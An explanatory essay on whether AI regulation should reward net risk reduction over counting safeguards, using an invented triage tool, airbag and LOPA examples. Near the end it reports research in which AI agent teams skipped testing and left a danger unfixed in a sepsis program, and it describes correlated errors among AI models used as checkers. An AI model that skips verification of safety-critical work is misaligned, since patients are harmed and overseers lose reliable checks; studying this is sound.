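# Whether AI regulation should reward net risk reduction rather than counting safeguards

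## What a safety rule for AI can check

Laws, official guidance and technical standards on artificial intelligence (AI) all aim to keep AI systems from harming people, but they differ in what they check. One approach is to check that the company behind a system has put certain protections in place, such as a person who reviews the system's decisions or a log of everything it did. Another is to check how safe the system is, by testing it or counting the injuries it causes. These checks can give different results, because a company may install every protection on a list and still sell a dangerous product, and a product with few protections may be safer than whatever it replaced. The dispute is over whether a rule should reward the protections themselves or net risk reduction, which is the fall in total risk after subtracting any new risks that the protections create.

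Three documents matter most in that dispute. The EU AI Act, a binding law that the European Union published in July 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places most of its duties on a "high-risk" class of systems. An amendment of 8 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), eased the Act's introduction. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

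The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, places NIST's approach within enterprise risk management, in which an organisation handles risk through its internal procedures.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an AI "management system", meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) describe the standard's focus as organisational, with limited attention to the product.

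### A triage tool and the words for its risks

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that reads an emergency patient's age, symptoms and vital signs and recommends how soon a doctor should see the patient. A nurse accepts or changes the recommendation. Annex III of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the program would ordinarily be subject to the Act's stricter requirements.

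The Act's definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, supply most of the vocabulary. The company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the *provider*, and the hospital that uses it is the *deployer*. A hospital that built its own tool and used it under its own name would be both. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The 2026 amendment kept that wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The definition gives no formula for combining probability and severity, and it does not settle how many needlessly long waits weigh as much as one death.

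A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. The Act doesn't define the word, but the Commission's slides treat it as standard in EU product law. One hazard of the triage tool is a heart attack that the software classifies as indigestion; the harm is what the patient suffers by then waiting three hours. A *safeguard* is any technical or organisational measure meant to lower risk, which official texts often call a "control" or "risk management measure". The slides list the definition of *risk* among the mismatches between the Act and the ISO/IEC standards. They contrast the Act's definition with one in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on an expected result, so that better-than-expected results count too.

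### Four things an inspector could look at

An inspector judging whether the triage tool is acceptable could begin by checking its safeguards, such as whether the software raises an alarm when a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low, whether a nurse must confirm every "not urgent" ranking, and whether the system keeps a log. A rule that requires specific safeguards like these is a *prescriptive rule*.

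The inspector could instead check whether the company listed the ways the tool might fail, decided what to do about each, made someone responsible, and revised the plan when a hospital reported trouble. A *management-based rule* requires the company to manage risk in this way but lets it choose the safeguards. These rules vary in how much they demand. One example in *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) is Massachusetts, which required large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less of them but did not require them to carry out the plans.

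A rule can also check how well the tool performs in tests. The company might run the software on 10,000 past cases with known patient outcomes and report how often it ranked a critically ill patient too low. An *outcome-based rule* could cap that error rate and let the company choose how to meet the cap.

Last, the inspector could look at what happened to patients in the hospitals that use the tool. An outcome-based rule can set a limit here too, but the law often leaves this to *liability*, where an injured patient sues and a court decides who pays. According to Kaminski, risk regulation acts mostly before the harm and is not usually designed to compensate anyone, while liability does compensate people, and firms also learn from the lawsuits what went wrong. Coglianese and Lazer add that the threat of a lawsuit is sometimes too weak to make firms behave well, as with pollution. It may be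 weak in triage too, since a family may never learn that a program ranked their relative eleventh in the queue.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study that Microsoft funded, points out that liability for a machine's failure generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen it and what precautions they took. A court considering a death may therefore end up reviewing the same safeguards as an inspector.

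Writers on regulation use several names for these rules. Coglianese and Lazer call prescriptive rules "technology-based" and outcome-based rules "performance-based". *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) gives "command-and-control" as another name for prescriptive rules and "process-oriented" for management-based ones. Engineers use different categories. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides verification into "controls" and "testing", and its controls include both organisational safeguards and the firm's management process.

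### When each kind of rule suits

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting, and producing outputs, which include the harm it does to others as well as the goods it sells. Management-based rules apply to the planning, prescriptive rules to the acting, and outcome-based rules to the outputs. Coglianese and Lazer argue that any of these would work if regulators knew everything, because a perfect list of equipment and a perfect limit on harm would produce the same result. Regulators know much less than that, so the choice depends on what they can realistically find out.

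In their account, the choice of rule depends on two conditions. The first is how similar the regulated firms are to each other and how little they change over time. If every plant runs the same stable process, the regulator can work out the right equipment once and require it everywhere. The second is how easily the regulator can measure the outputs it cares about, or something closely tied to them. If measuring is easy, the regulator can set a limit and let each firm find the least costly way to meet it. Together, the two conditions give four cases.

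| | Harm is cheap to measure | Harm is costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike and stable** | Prescriptive or outcome-based rules can work | Prescriptive rules |
| **Firms vary or change quickly** | Outcome-based rules | Management-based rules |

American meat inspection is an example of the bottom right-hand case. Federal inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot reliably detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards in their processes and identify the points where they could remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Plants had to set a limit at each point, monitor it and keep records. Inspectors could then review the plan and the records, and still take their own samples.

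Management-based rules are used in that case partly by default, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge the weakness. The regulator gives firms freedom because it lacks the information to do otherwise, and a firm that gains nothing from a costly safety plan will probably not put much effort into it. They also say their scheme only indicates what is likely to work, other things being equal. For example, good management might work better than the available technology even in an industry where all the firms are alike.

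*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that regulators should mainly require AI firms to run a serious process for managing risk, with narrower rules where a problem and its remedy are well understood. AI products change quickly and differ too much in design and use for one set of required features. Their harmful outputs can be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. A fixed rule may also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator forbids a program to use race as an input, for example, the program can still learn to discriminate from postal codes.

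The argument is persuasive for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which people use for almost anything. It is a good deal weaker for the triage tool. Coglianese and Crum themselves allow, in a footnote, that performance tests remain reasonable for AI with a narrow and well-defined task, and their example is a car's braking system, which should pass the ordinary braking test whether or not it contains AI. A triage tool has one task and a recognisable way of failing at it, so it is nearer to the brake than to the chatbot. Nor is the cost of measurement fixed: if testing gets cheaper or hospital records get better, a product can move from the right-hand column to the left. (Coglianese is an author of most of the work on this point, so the agreement between these papers is not independent confirmation.)

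### Predicted performance and observed harm

The word "outcome" covers two things here, which are clearer if called "predicted performance" and "observed harm." A tool's score on 10,000 old cases is a prediction, made before release, of how it will behave, while the number of patients it harms is observed after release. Coglianese and Lazer count both a requirement that a product pass a safety test and a limit on measured emissions as performance standards. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, their report of a Harvard workshop for regulators and researchers, Coglianese and Nash (2003) describe a participant who distinguished a computer simulation of a nuclear plant, which is a prediction, from a smokestack monitor, which measures actual emissions.

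The AI Act has terms for both. "Testing data" is used to confirm a system's expected performance before it goes on sale. "Post-market monitoring" means that the provider collects experience from actual use, and a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights. The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a high performance score is evidence about risk only if the test counts the errors that hurt people. A triage tool could rank 99 patients in 100 correctly, and so perform very well in the Act's sense, even if the hundredth is nearly always a patient with the same rare and fatal condition.

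The more closely a prediction is linked to what would be observed, the better it can replace an observation. Coglianese and Lazer give an example where the link is almost perfect, since a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs without a detector. The link between a triage score and deaths is weaker. The patients in a new hospital may differ from those in the old records, and nurses who come to trust the tool may stop correcting it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can guarantee how a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, will behave across the open-ended conditions of real use. This is true, but a regulator rarely needs a guarantee, and for a tool with one task, a large and well-chosen test is still much better evidence than no test.

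Measuring observed harm avoids the problem of prediction, but the evidence comes late, and when the harm is rare it takes a long time to collect enough. Suppose the tool ranks 30,000 patients and its errors kill nobody. By the usual rule of thumb (divide three by the number of cases), the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one death in 10,000 patients, and that assumes it would have noticed every such death. The workshop participants in Coglianese and Nash's report made the same point about fires and nuclear accidents, where regulators have to rely on prediction because they cannot wait for enough disasters to count. Firms may also have an incentive not to look for harm. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors its AI closely produces evidence that can be used to punish it, while one that barely monitors can plead ignorance.

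### Why a regulator might prefer to check safeguards

A regulator can have good reasons to inspect against a list of safeguards. An inspector can easily establish whether an alarm or a log is present. Reed and colleagues, who criticize the AI Act on this point, grant that an authority can verify whether testing took place and whether documents are complete without judging quality. That makes inspection cheap and makes two inspectors likely to reach the same answer. The regulator can also require the safeguards before the software is used with any patients, when there is no harm to observe.

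The workshop participants said that some companies, especially small ones, would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to find out how to reach a target, and that many dislike the discretion a vague target gives inspectors. They also suggested that required designs may be better where the danger is high and a known technology works well. For example, if an alarm for low blood pressure reliably catches the worst triage errors, it makes little sense to leave every provider to rediscover it.

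When that workshop met, outcome-based rules had less evidence behind them than their appeal suggested. Several participants thought them preferable in the vast majority of situations, but Coglianese and Nash searched for a systematic study comparing them with other kinds of rule and found none. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still warned regulators not to treat them as a panacea. Outcome-based rules can also become less strict in practice. Reed and colleagues describe how British financial and data protection rules that are absolute on paper come to require something closer to due diligence once the regulator issues guidance and treats firms that follow it more leniently.

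According to Reed and colleagues, whether following the list makes an AI system safer depends on how well the regulator predicted which processes would prevent the harm. Management-based rules have the same problem when an inspector confirms that a risk assessment exists without checking its quality. Some workshop participants called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf" because a firm can comply fully without anyone having worked out how much safety the required equipment provides, and its compliance makes that question easy to avoid.

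## What net risk reduction means

Net risk reduction is the risk in some reference situation, called the *baseline*, minus the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. For the triage tool, the baseline might be the same software with every safeguard switched off. The remaining risk, called the *overall residual risk*, covers the whole system, so it includes any new risk that the safeguards create.

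> net risk reduction = baseline risk − overall residual risk

If the baseline is the same system without safeguards, the overall residual risk is the baseline risk, minus what the safeguards prevent, plus what they create. The definition then simplifies:

> net risk reduction = risk prevented − risk created

Suppose that, for every 10,000 patients, an alarm for low blood pressure saves 12 whom the software would have ranked too low, but its false alarms harm 4 others by drawing nurses away from them. The net reduction is 8 patients harmed. A provider that looked only at the hazard of unnoticed low blood pressure would find hardly any *residual risk* (the risk that remains from a single hazard). It would report the 12 patients saved and miss the 4 harmed.

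Counting harms like this treats them all as equally severe. If the 12 patients would have died and the 4 merely waited an extra hour, 8 understates what the alarm achieves, and a proper calculation would have to weight each harm by its severity. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, adds that people also care about whether a risk is voluntary, fairly distributed or potentially catastrophic, none of which appears in an expected number of harms. (Whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss at all is a separate objection, and a more serious one where rights are at stake.)

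A measure is called a safeguard because of what it is meant to do, whatever the result of this subtraction. The alarm would still be a safeguard if it hurt more patients than it saved.

### Risks that come from reducing other risks

Much of the vocabulary for these side effects comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies on health and environmental policy. The *target risk* is the one a measure is mainly meant to reduce. A *countervailing risk* is the chance of a bad outcome from the measure itself. Wiener later described the aim of good policy as maximising the gap between the two, which is the second formula above, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998). Sunstein wanted the US Congress to require agencies to minimise net risks, and wanted courts to treat a decision that raised total risk as unlawful.

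Airbags are Wiener's clearest example, because the US road safety agency had counted both the lives they saved and the deaths they caused. By 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, a net gain of 1,481 lives. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a net gain of 132. A checklist would record each type as one safeguard, even though driver-side airbags had killed one person for every 79 they saved and passenger-side airbags had killed one for every five.

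Wiener also uses airbags to distinguish two ways of responding to a countervailing risk. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, so it exchanges one risk for another. A "smart" airbag that adjusted to the passenger could reduce both risks, which Wiener calls "risk-superior". A regulator that only checks whether an airbag is present gives manufacturers no reason to develop the smart one.

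Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by who bears them and what kind of harm they involve. The table lists their four types, following the explanation in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of their book. The triage alarm examples are invented.

| | The same people bear the new risk | Other people bear it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Risk offset*: nurses take a silent alarm as reassurance, so patients whose low blood pressure it misses wait longer | *Risk transfer*: false alarms delay other patients in the queue |
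| **Different kind of harm** | *Risk substitution*: a patient whom the alarm flags suffers a complication from an unnecessary test | *Risk transformation*: nurses who answer constant alarms become exhausted |

Esty writes that Graham and Wiener think regulators most often overlook countervailing risks that are outside their mandate and fall on people with no voice in the decision. For instance, an office that approves triage software may never hear about the nurses' exhaustion.

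The size of a countervailing risk varies widely from case to case. One chapter of the book finds that chlorinating drinking water less would lower the risk of cancer, but that the extra water-borne disease would probably outweigh the benefit. Another finds that the carcinogens in fish pose a minute risk compared with the heart disease that eating more fish could prevent. Wiener cautions that some claims about countervailing risks are exaggerated, and is almost sure that the previous three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm.

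Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, accept the basic idea but object that its supporters count only the bad side effects. A tighter US limit on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, reduced air pollution as intended and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. A method that subtracts side harms but ignores side benefits will make regulation look worse than it is. The criticism is fair, but the formula can account for it if "risk prevented" includes every harm a safeguard prevents, whether or not that was the safeguard's purpose. If the hospital also learns from the triage tool's audit log that one ward is dangerously short of staff on Sundays, the harm this avoids belongs in the total.

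Similar side effects have already appeared in AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on the use of AI in scientific peer review, describes how measures to detect AI-written text or manipulation can lead to false accusations and extra checking work. Sophisticated users may learn to evade a detector while its mistakes continue to harm ordinary users. The paper concludes that a safeguard's evaluation should cover how much it blocks, what errors it makes, who bears them and how people change their behaviour in response.

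### Three tools and three rankings

In this invented example, three companies sell triage tools, and we assume we know how many patients in every 10,000 come to harm with each tool, both with and without its safeguards. All the harms are equally severe.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safeguards | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Harms without safeguards | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Harms the safeguards prevent | 30 | 60 | 2 |
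| Harms the safeguards create | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Harms with safeguards | 90 | 45 | 28 |
| Net reduction | 10 | 55 | 2 |

A regulator that counts safeguards would rank the tools A, B, C. One that measures net risk reduction would rank them B, A, C, because B's three safeguards reduce risk more than five times as much as A's twelve. One that measures overall residual risk would rank them C, B, A, because C is the safest for patients, even though it has the fewest safeguards and they have reduced its risk the least.

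Tool A does badly on either measure of risk, which is a reason to distrust the safeguard count. But the example also shows a problem with rewarding risk reduction. Tool B gets the largest reward partly because it started out so dangerous, while the company that made Tool C, which was fairly safe from the start, gets almost nothing. If the reward were a lighter inspection or a lower fee, the regulator would be favouring a product that harms 45 patients over one that harms 28.

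The net reduction can also depend on how a company describes its product. Suppose the software in tool C never ranks a patient with chest pain as "not urgent", and that without this feature the tool would harm 70 patients instead of 30. If the company calls the feature part of the basic design, the tool's net reduction is 2. If it calls the feature a safeguard, the baseline rises to 70 and the reduction to 42, although patient outcomes are the same.

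### Choosing the baseline

The regulator can avoid this problem by comparing all three tools with doctors working without any tool. Suppose those doctors would harm 60 patients in every 10,000. Tool C would then prevent 32 of those harms and tool B would prevent 15, while tool A would cause 30 more. A hospital that bought tool A for its twelve safeguards would make its patients worse off, even though the safeguards reduce the harm the software would otherwise cause.

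With the shared baseline, the tools rank C, B, A by net reduction, the same order as by overall residual risk. The two rankings always match when the baseline is shared, because each tool's net reduction is that baseline minus its residual risk. Rewarding reduction and rewarding low remaining risk therefore conflict only when each tool has its own baseline.

Comparing a tool with its own unprotected version shows whether the safeguards work, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to keep the alarm. A regulator deciding whether to allow the tool in hospitals should use the shared baseline, because it needs to know what would happen to patients without the tool. The argument for rewarding net risk reduction is more defensible when it uses the shared baseline.

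Wiener applies the same principle to workers who remove asbestos from buildings. The countervailing risk is only the amount by which their risk of injury exceeds the risk in the jobs they would otherwise do. Similarly, the triage tool should be compared with the care patients would actually get without it. That care could come from an experienced doctor in one hospital and an exhausted junior doctor in another, so the same tool could increase risk in the first hospital and reduce it in the second.

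### Deciding when risk is low enough

A net reduction is only an amount, so a regulator that must approve or refuse a product also needs an *acceptance criterion*, a stated test of whether the risk is low enough. Three kinds of criteria are common in other safety fields.

**A fixed numerical limit.** If the regulator allowed at most 40 harms per 10,000 patients, only tool C would pass. *Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, describes a German rule for transport that derives such a limit from the risks people already live with. The rule starts from the rate of death from technological causes among children between 5 and 15, the lowest of any age group, which it sets at 2 per 10,000 people a year. A new transport system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000. A limit is easy to state and treats every company alike, but someone has to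 choose the number, and Sunstein found that US agencies differed widely in the cancer risk they considered acceptable.

The **as low as reasonably practicable** test, used in British nuclear regulation, requires a company to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes this threshold as "gross disproportion" between cost and risk reduction. ONR has no formula for it, but for high risks its starting point is a cost ten times the benefit. Suppose society values preventing one triage harm at €50,000, and a further safeguard would prevent ten. The benefit is €500,000, so at a factor of ten the provider would have to install the safeguard unless it cost more than about €5 million.

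Tool B could fail this test if a cheap improvement was available, even though it is already safer than the doctors. Tool A could pass if nobody knew how to improve it at a reasonable cost. ONR therefore combines the test with numerical levels above which it considers a risk unacceptable except in unusual circumstances. Most of these levels are policy rather than law, and the duty to do what is reasonably practicable still applies below them. ONR also prefers avoiding a hazard to adding protection against it. Rewarding reduction from each product's own baseline would encourage the opposite, because a hazard that the designers avoided is not counted in the baseline.

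**No worse than what it replaces.** French rules for rail and similar transport require a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as an equivalent existing one. If the doctors are the existing system, tools B and C pass and tool A fails. Because the requirement is for overall safety, the new system may distribute its risks differently, as Haugen and Rausand point out. A triage tool that harmed fewer patients in total but more children could still pass. The test also becomes stricter as technology improves. Once tool B is in general use, its successor has to keep harms to 45 or fewer. According to Global Railway Review, railway assessors turn to explicit risk estimation when simpler methods, including this kind of comparison, are unavailable. That makes sense, because it can be easier to show that a new signal is as safe as the old one than to estimate how many deaths either will cause.

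A stricter wording than any of these requires companies to reduce risk "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. The first draft of the EU AI Act used that phrase. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called it unworkable, because a company can always add one more safeguard. The paper cites medical devices, where the European Commission had insisted on a similar reading. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where to stop, and some consultants advised companies to record their cost calculations in a separate document.

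Ignoring cost can also increase the total harm. Suppose another safeguard would cut tool B's harms from 45 to 43 but make it so expensive that one hospital in five went back to using doctors alone, with 60 harms. The average across hospitals would rise to 46.4. A safeguard can have the same effect by making a tool less useful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the analogy of a speed limit of five kilometres an hour, which would prevent most car accidents but also most of the benefits of cars. They still think a system whose risks remain intolerable relative to its benefits should stay off the market, even if its maker has done everything possible.

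### Marginal risk and open models

The same choice of baseline is central to a debate about *open-weight* AI models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Someone could use such a model to help plan a biological attack, but they might get the same help from a search engine or another company's chatbot. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds to what already exists. It is net risk reduction with the sign reversed, so a release with zero marginal risk leaves overall risk unchanged.

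*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open model with existing tools and with closed models, which the public can use but not download. An open model that exceeds the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring, while one that is well behind would get lighter measures. The paper acknowledges that most current evaluations don't make these comparisons systematically.

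OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, shows how the comparison works. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on a test of the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed to make a biological weapon. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but the leading Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well. If dangerous users could already download an equally capable model, releasing another would seem to add little risk.

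The comparison with the other open models is much better evidence for that conclusion than the comparison with the closed one. A company can monitor who uses a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A test of what a model knows leaves out most of the safeguards around it, so two models with the same score may carry different risks.

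The result also depends on the baseline, so claims about marginal risk may not be comparable if developers choose different ones. If the baseline is updated to include each new release, total risk can rise a lot while each increase looks small. For example, if ten successive releases each add 5% to the risk that existed before them, total risk rises by about 63%, but a developer that compared its model only with the previous one would never report more than 5%. The French transport rule avoids this problem in principle because it allows no increase. A regulator that allows small increases would need to fix the baseline at some date or set an upper limit on total risk.

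### The argument in steps

The case for rewarding net risk reduction instead of counting safeguards consists of six steps:

1. **Safeguards do not simply add up.** Several may fail for the same reason, or interfere with each other. If each one reliably lowered the risk further, a count would be a reasonable substitute for measuring it.
2. **Current instruments reward having safeguards.** If the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 already rewarded lower risk in practice, there would be little to reform.
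3. **Outcome-based rules have done better elsewhere.** Other industries have tried both approaches, and their record should show whether rules about results made people safer.
4. **The risk of an AI system can be measured.** The three-tool example simply supplied the numbers, while a real regulator would have to estimate them well enough to tell a tool like B from a tool like A.
5. **The measure resists manipulation.** Companies would have a reason to choose easy tests or a flattering baseline, and a measure that they could easily distort might be worse than a checklist.
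6. **Harms may be offset against each other.** Subtracting 5 new harms from 60 prevented ones assumes that the law may trade one person's injury for another's safety.

The sections that follow examine each step in turn.

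## Why adding safeguards may not lower risk

The case against counting safeguards starts with the claim that their protection does not simply add up. An extra safeguard may fail in the same cases as the existing ones, adding cost but very little protection. It may also do harm by introducing a hazard, letting everyone assume that someone else is checking, using up time, or encouraging people to take more risks. Engineers have good data on shared failures, but the evidence that extra safeguards do harm is patchier, and much of it comes from outside AI.

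### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the triage tool sometimes ranks a critically ill patient too low, and two automatic checks look for these errors. Each check misses 10% of them. If the misses are unrelated, the second check catches 90% of the errors the first one misses, and only 1% get past both. But both checks may rely on the same blood pressure cuff, and when the cuff gives a false reading, they both miss the error. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

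Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, credit K. N. Fleming with introducing the *beta-factor model* of these failures in 1975, and call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model divides a safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction, β (beta), has a shared cause that disables every safeguard in the group, and the rest happen independently. If *p* is the probability that one safeguard fails when needed, the probability that *n* similar safeguards all fail is roughly:

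> βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a fifth of the failures have a shared cause, the two checks let through 0.02 + 0.08², or 2.64% of the errors.

| Similar checks, each missing 10% | No shared failures | A fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Adding more checks of the same type can never bring the figure below 2%. The provider would do better to remove some of the shared causes of failure, for instance by giving one check its own sensor. If that cut β from 20% to 10%, two checks would let through 1.81%, which is lower than the right-hand column can reach with any number of checks. A regulator that counted safeguards would still prefer the tool with four checks to this one with two.

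The model overstates the risk when safeguards are of different kinds, because in it a shared cause always disables all of them. For example, a nurse can see that a patient has turned grey without using the blood pressure cuff. Rausand and Lundteigen list the features that tend to make safeguards fail together, including shared design, software, staff, procedures and location. They recommend separating the safeguards, making them different from each other and keeping the whole design simple.

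Engineers have often underestimated β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They proposed values of 11% to 20% for different types of safety equipment, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The installations varied a lot, and some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups. A 37-question checklist for estimating β in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives at most 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report the complaint that fixing one or a few of the weaknesses on the list may not change the resulting β.

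### Shared errors among AI checkers

AI developers often use one AI model to check another's answers, and several models when they want more certainty. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much certainty the extra models provide. They built ten "judges" by giving each of five open-weight models two different sets of instructions. The judges then chose the better answer in 1,133 pairs where the right choice was known. The average correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ (rho), was 0.21, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

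> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. (The formula measures statistical information. It doesn't mean that a panel of three or four judges would vote as accurately as the ten.)

More capable models made fewer errors but shared more of them. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each chose correctly in 91% to 93% of cases, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Choosing a second checker from another company made little difference in Hossain and colleagues' tests, since judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, had found that models from the same developer share more errors. *Decision Models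 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge, although it covers only two judges of that type.

Mixing strong and weak models produced more independent evidence. On one dataset the mixed panel also voted more accurately than any other panel, but on another it was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Independence is valuable, but a poor checker can still be worse than a good one even when its blind spots are less common.

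### Giving credit only for independent layers

The chemical industry addresses this problem with *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). An analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. Suppose a faulty valve would overfill a tank once every ten years, an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, and a separate drainage system fails one time in ten. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 per year, or one accident every 10,000 years. The analyst then compares this rate with a target.

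Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent, so analysts may credit only independent layers. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026), Bridges and Dowell, two of the method's originators, and their co-author Massello call this the most important rule. If layers share a cause of failure, the analyst has to use a more detailed method. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent, with separate components but a shared supply of compressed air, electricity or cooling water.

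Bridges and colleagues describe a safeguard that earns little credit even when it is present. A pressure safety valve fails between 0.1% and 2% of the time. It works only if the isolation valves on either side of it are open, and several companies found that workers had left those valves closed 1% to 4% of the time, with tags certifying that they were open. An inspector with a checklist would have counted both the safety valve and the tag. Because of the closed valves, the committee writing the industry's guidebook set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 10% until a site could prove a lower one or install something more reliable.

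A company also can't take credit for a layer unless it maintains the layer, tests it and keeps records. Bridges and colleagues say that companies often break these rules, for example by copying a failure probability from a handbook without checking whether their own equipment achieves it. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven analyses that fuel companies produced after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, and found similar problems. Some handled dependence between layers inconsistently, and most contained data that was inappropriate or very uncertain. At one site, operators watched the tank gauges and had a separate high-level alarm, but both safeguards relied on someone to start the shutdown by hand.

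Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is much closer to measuring risk reduction than to counting safeguards. However, it covers one scenario at a time, so if a protection layer creates a new hazard, the results include that harm only if someone analyses the new hazard too.

### New hazards and diffused responsibility

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the danger, because an extra guard might be working for the attackers. In another of his examples, retold in Institutional Investor, designers add two engines to an aircraft in case the others stop, which doubles the number of engines that could explode. Sagan also described "social shirking", where each guard makes less effort because others are on duty.

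Sagan's argument depends heavily on how much guards shirk. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's model, in which a guard working alone is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn then tried versions in which each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by a proportion instead. The table shows the chance of stopping an attack under these assumptions, if an attack must get past every guard to succeed.

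| Guards | 15 points less for each addition (Sagan) | 15% less for each addition | 5% less for each addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the proportional versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently think that more than a handful of guards can help. He also noted that guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, so a larger force could make each guard braver. Nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects are. Bunn proposed collecting it from exercises in which mock attackers test a site's defences, because managers can't tell from either model whether a sixth guard would help at their plant.

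Teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can have a similar problem. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams did better on business goals but worse on ethical ones. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so every program missed too many cases or cost too much.

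Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

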